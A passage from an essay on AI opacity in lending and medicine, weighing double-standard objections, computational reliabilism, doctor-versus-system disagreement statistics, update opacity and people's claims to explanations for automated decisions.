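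The difference may depend on how strong a person's reasons are. *People confabulate with high confidence* (Rebouillat, Leonetti and Kouider, 2021) found that people confidently made up reasons when they had little internal basis for a decision. Someone choosing between two similar faces may have almost no reason for the choice, whereas someone who always picks the larger home can easily say so. If this carries over to lending, a loan officer's explanations would be least trustworthy for borderline applicants.

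The first premise is therefore true of some human decisions, but the evidence doesn't support it as a general rule. Choosing a home is also a matter of taste, so the results from Morris and colleagues may not apply to professional judgments.

### Questions, promises and repeated mistakes

Hatherley considers the double-standard charge as it applies to update opacity, where experts can't say why a new version of a model gives a different answer. Human experts also change their minds, and medical guidelines change without every doctor knowing why. Hatherley accepts that such changes can cause trouble too. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, advice to health workers on protective equipment kept changing without clear reasons, which left many doctors confused and distrustful.

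When a doctor treats two similar patients differently, a colleague can ask why. The doctor may mention a new trial or a detail in the second patient's history. A model can change its answer dramatically after a minor update, and its users can't question it to find out whether the change had a good basis.

Even if people sometimes make up their reasons, questioning them may still be useful, because giving a reason is partly a commitment. A loan officer who tells an applicant she refused him because of his debts will face criticism if she approves someone with the same debts a week later. This gives her an incentive to follow the stated reason in future, even if it wasn't her real reason the first time. There is some evidence that reports can change people in this way. According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a review of research on consciousness, experimenters lastingly changed people's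 attitudes by secretly switching their answers in a moral survey.

A SHAP explanation has no such effect on the network it describes. The lender's staff can still make a commitment, such as promising to approve the applicant if she pays off a debt, whatever the network's next score is. So this objection supports keeping someone answerable for a system's decisions, but it doesn't require the lender to reject the system.

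Hatherley also points out that one system can affect millions of decisions. Suppose three lenders each wrongly refuse 5 per cent of good borrowers. If their loan officers make mistakes independently, all three lenders will refuse about one good borrower in 8,000. If the lenders use the same model and it makes the same mistakes for each of them, all three will refuse one in 20, because each lender's mistakes, though no more numerous than before, now affect the same people.

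Zerilli and colleagues reply that higher stakes call for more transparency from any decision-maker, human or machine. A supreme court's rulings, for example, also affect millions of people. This is a fair defence of a single standard, but that standard still requires more transparency from a widely used model than from an ordinary loan officer.

Hill instead disputes the argument's second premise. The hidden processes behind human decisions are fairly similar from person to person and have changed slowly, while those of AI systems vary with their data and goals and can change fast. People are familiar with ordinary prejudice, but a model may discriminate in a way nobody has seen before. Hill concedes that there might be no relevant difference between humans and AI if only one kind of opaque AI existed, it changed as slowly as humans do, and people had observed it for a long time. A locked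 system with years of records comes close to meeting these conditions, so Hill's objection applies mainly to new or frequently updated systems.

In *AI and the expert*, Ross (2022) argues that specialists are a better comparison for AI systems than ordinary people are. Most people can't follow a meteorologist's reasoning, but it is reasonable for them to evacuate when one predicts a hurricane. Ross argues that people want transparency mainly as a sign of trustworthiness, which they might be able to establish in other ways. However, another meteorologist can check the reasoning behind the forecast. With tool opacity, no expert can do this, so a system's track record has to provide much more of the evidence that it is trustworthy.

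### Computational reliabilism

Computational reliabilism is the view that a reliable process justifies belief in its outputs, even if nobody can explain how it produced them. Similarly, people were justified in trusting their eyes long before anyone understood the retina.

Hatherley quotes a definition of justified belief that Durán and Formanek developed for computer simulations in 2018. Under this definition, a person's belief at a given time is justified at that time if it results from a reliable simulation. Later work by Durán and others lists three indicators of an AI system's reliability: its technical quality, including its design and maintenance; its use of established scientific knowledge; and its fit with the broader goals of the communities that have to accept its results.

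Vaassen cites the philosopher Alex London's observation that common medical interventions often work through mechanisms that researchers don't fully understand. A hospital can still reasonably use a drug like this if trials show that it helps patients.

A system that is reliable for one task may not be reliable for another, though. The pneumonia networks of the 1990s, for example, predicted deaths reliably, but using them to decide who needed care could have been dangerous. A trial in which doctors acted on the networks' advice might have revealed this, but it would have put patients at risk.

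### A doctor and a system disagree

Hatherley describes a specialist who concludes that treatment x is best for a patient, while a neural network recommends treatment y. The specialist and the network have the same evidence and comparable expertise. A reliabilist would advise deferring to whichever is more reliable, but here neither is more reliable.

Suppose the hospital has records of 1,000 similar cases in which one of two treatments was right. The doctor and the system were each right about 800 patients, and they disagreed about 200:

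| Patients they disagreed about | Doctor right | System right |
|---|---|---|
| With kidney disease | 45 | 15 |
| Without kidney disease | 55 | 85 |
| All | 100 | 100 |

The doctor has no reason to prefer either recommendation based on overall records alone. But the doctor's choice is right 75 per cent of the time if the patient has kidney disease, and the system's choice is right about 61 per cent of the time if the patient doesn't.

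Average accuracy doesn't settle the case because the patient belongs to many groups at once. Hatherley notes that one could compare the doctor and the system across the whole population, the local community, a protected group or people with a particular disease. The results might differ, and there may be no obvious reason to prefer one comparison. Narrower groups fit the patient better but contain fewer past cases. For example, the hospital might have records of only three disagreements about patients over 80 with kidney disease.

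An explanation can help when there are no further records to check. An engineer could rerun the system with different kidney test results. If the recommendation never changed, the doctor would know that it didn't depend on results she considered crucial. She still wouldn't know for certain whether she or the system was right, but she would have a specific reason to doubt the system in this case.

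AI systems clearly outperform doctors on some difficult diagnostic tests, and a grandmaster who disagrees with AlphaZero about a chess move should normally assume that AlphaZero is right. Hatherley's 2025 claim that we can rarely, if ever, show that either the system or the expert is more reliable is now out of date.

Suppose the system had been right about 900 of the 1,000 patients and the doctor about 800. With only two treatments to choose from, they disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong. If they never made the same mistake, they would disagree about 300 patients, and the system would be right about 200 of them, or two thirds. Any overlap in their mistakes would raise that share. A doctor who always overrode the system would therefore harm her patients.

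She should still sometimes overrule it, for example if the patient has just told her about an allergy that isn't in the system's data. The system's track record comes from cases where it had the relevant facts.

With these figures, a hospital that rejected the system for its opacity and relied on the doctor alone would give the wrong treatment to 100 more patients in every 1,000. The Psychologist reports that a research team warned that stricter transparency standards for more accurate algorithms could harm social welfare. The magazine adds that this warning depends on the algorithms being more accurate, which needs clear evidence in each field.

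### When the tested version is gone

A drug's trial results remain useful because later patients get the same drug. Test results for a locked AI system also remain useful, as long as the patients and their data don't change much. But if the provider updates the system, the doctor may be relying on test results for an earlier version.

Measuring reliability again takes time. To estimate an accuracy of about 90 per cent to within one percentage point, with 95 per cent confidence, a hospital needs about

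1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.01² ≈ 3,460 cases

If the hospital learns the right answer for 100 patients a week, this takes about eight months. A provider that retrains the system monthly would change it about eight times before the hospital finished. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* raises a similar concern about full reviews of systems that developers retrain every few weeks or months.

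The provider could test each new version immediately on stored cases. This would catch many bad updates, but if the provider retrained the system because patients had changed, the stored cases would no longer represent current patients well. Hatherley adds that testing the system by itself isn't enough, because a more accurate version can still disrupt the doctor's sense of when to trust it.

A reliabilist could reply that the hospital should judge the whole process of maintaining, updating and testing the system, instead of each version separately. Durán and colleagues list maintenance as one of the signs of reliability. This is a good reply for a provider with a long record of similar updates, but such records build up slowly. If each monthly update had a 12 per cent chance of going wrong, a provider would still have about a 5 per cent chance of releasing 24 good ones in a row. Two years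 without a bad update therefore only make failure rates above about 12 per cent unlikely. They are also weak evidence about the effects of an unusually large change, such as a switch to a different underlying model.

### What reliability can't provide

Reliability is often enough for someone deciding whether to use a system. A lender wants to make fewer mistakes across thousands of loans, so it mainly needs an up-to-date error rate for applicants like its own and evidence that the system doesn't treat some groups much worse than others.

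An error rate shows how many decisions are wrong but not which ones. Sometimes people can find individual mistakes by checking the output against other evidence. *Practical Judgment* imagines security software that wrongly flags an unarmed person as a threat. An operator who looks at the video and sees no weapon can correct the mistake without knowing why the software made it, though she might not get the chance if the software controlled a weapon that fired by itself. A lender that refuses someone has no similar evidence to check, so even a rough explanation may be one of the few ways to spot an error.

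A declined applicant also needs more than a reliable system to contest the decision, because she can't learn anything about her own case from an error rate. Vaassen suggests that a person or a second system could check the result, which would allow an appeal without an explanation. This would correct some mistakes, but the applicant wouldn't know which facts to dispute or what evidence to send.

Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026) argue in *All you need is…. justification* that understanding why a decision is correct serves people better than seeing how an algorithm works. Justification can be more demanding than transparency. The tinned pineapple rule is transparent, but a lender required to justify it might have to drop it, however well it predicted defaults.

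People also need to know what affects a decision so that they can plan for it. Vaassen imagines that every application for a government job goes through a system called GOV-1, which selects candidates more reliably than any team of humans. If nobody knows which qualities GOV-1 selects for, people can't choose a degree or gain experience with those jobs in mind. Vaassen argues that this undermines their autonomy and that making the system more accurate wouldn't help.

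The remedy can be fairly modest, because applicants need to know which factors matter and how, but not how GOV-1 calculates its results. A human committee with secret criteria would cause the same problem, so this demand isn't a double standard. As with a lender's advice, though, an update to GOV-1 could make the information out of date.

Respecting a person may require giving them reasons for a decision even when it is correct. *What we owe to decision-subjects* (Grant, Behrends and Basl, 2023) argues that decision-makers owe people duties of consideration, which concern both what decision-makers believe about a person and how they act. Automated decisions sometimes violate these duties, and Grant and colleagues think this weighs heavily against opaque systems. A lender might violate these duties by treating an applicant as a bad risk on evidence that it can't connect to her finances. She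 could object even if she would have defaulted.

How much opacity matters depends on the decision. Few patients with a suspected tumour would accept a less accurate reading of their scan in return for a better explanation. A prisoner denied parole has a stronger claim to an explanation, because the board may keep him locked up for years based on its judgment of what he is likely to do. In the Florida records, short, readable rules predicted reoffending about as well as more complex models, so the board might lose little accuracy by using a system it could explain.
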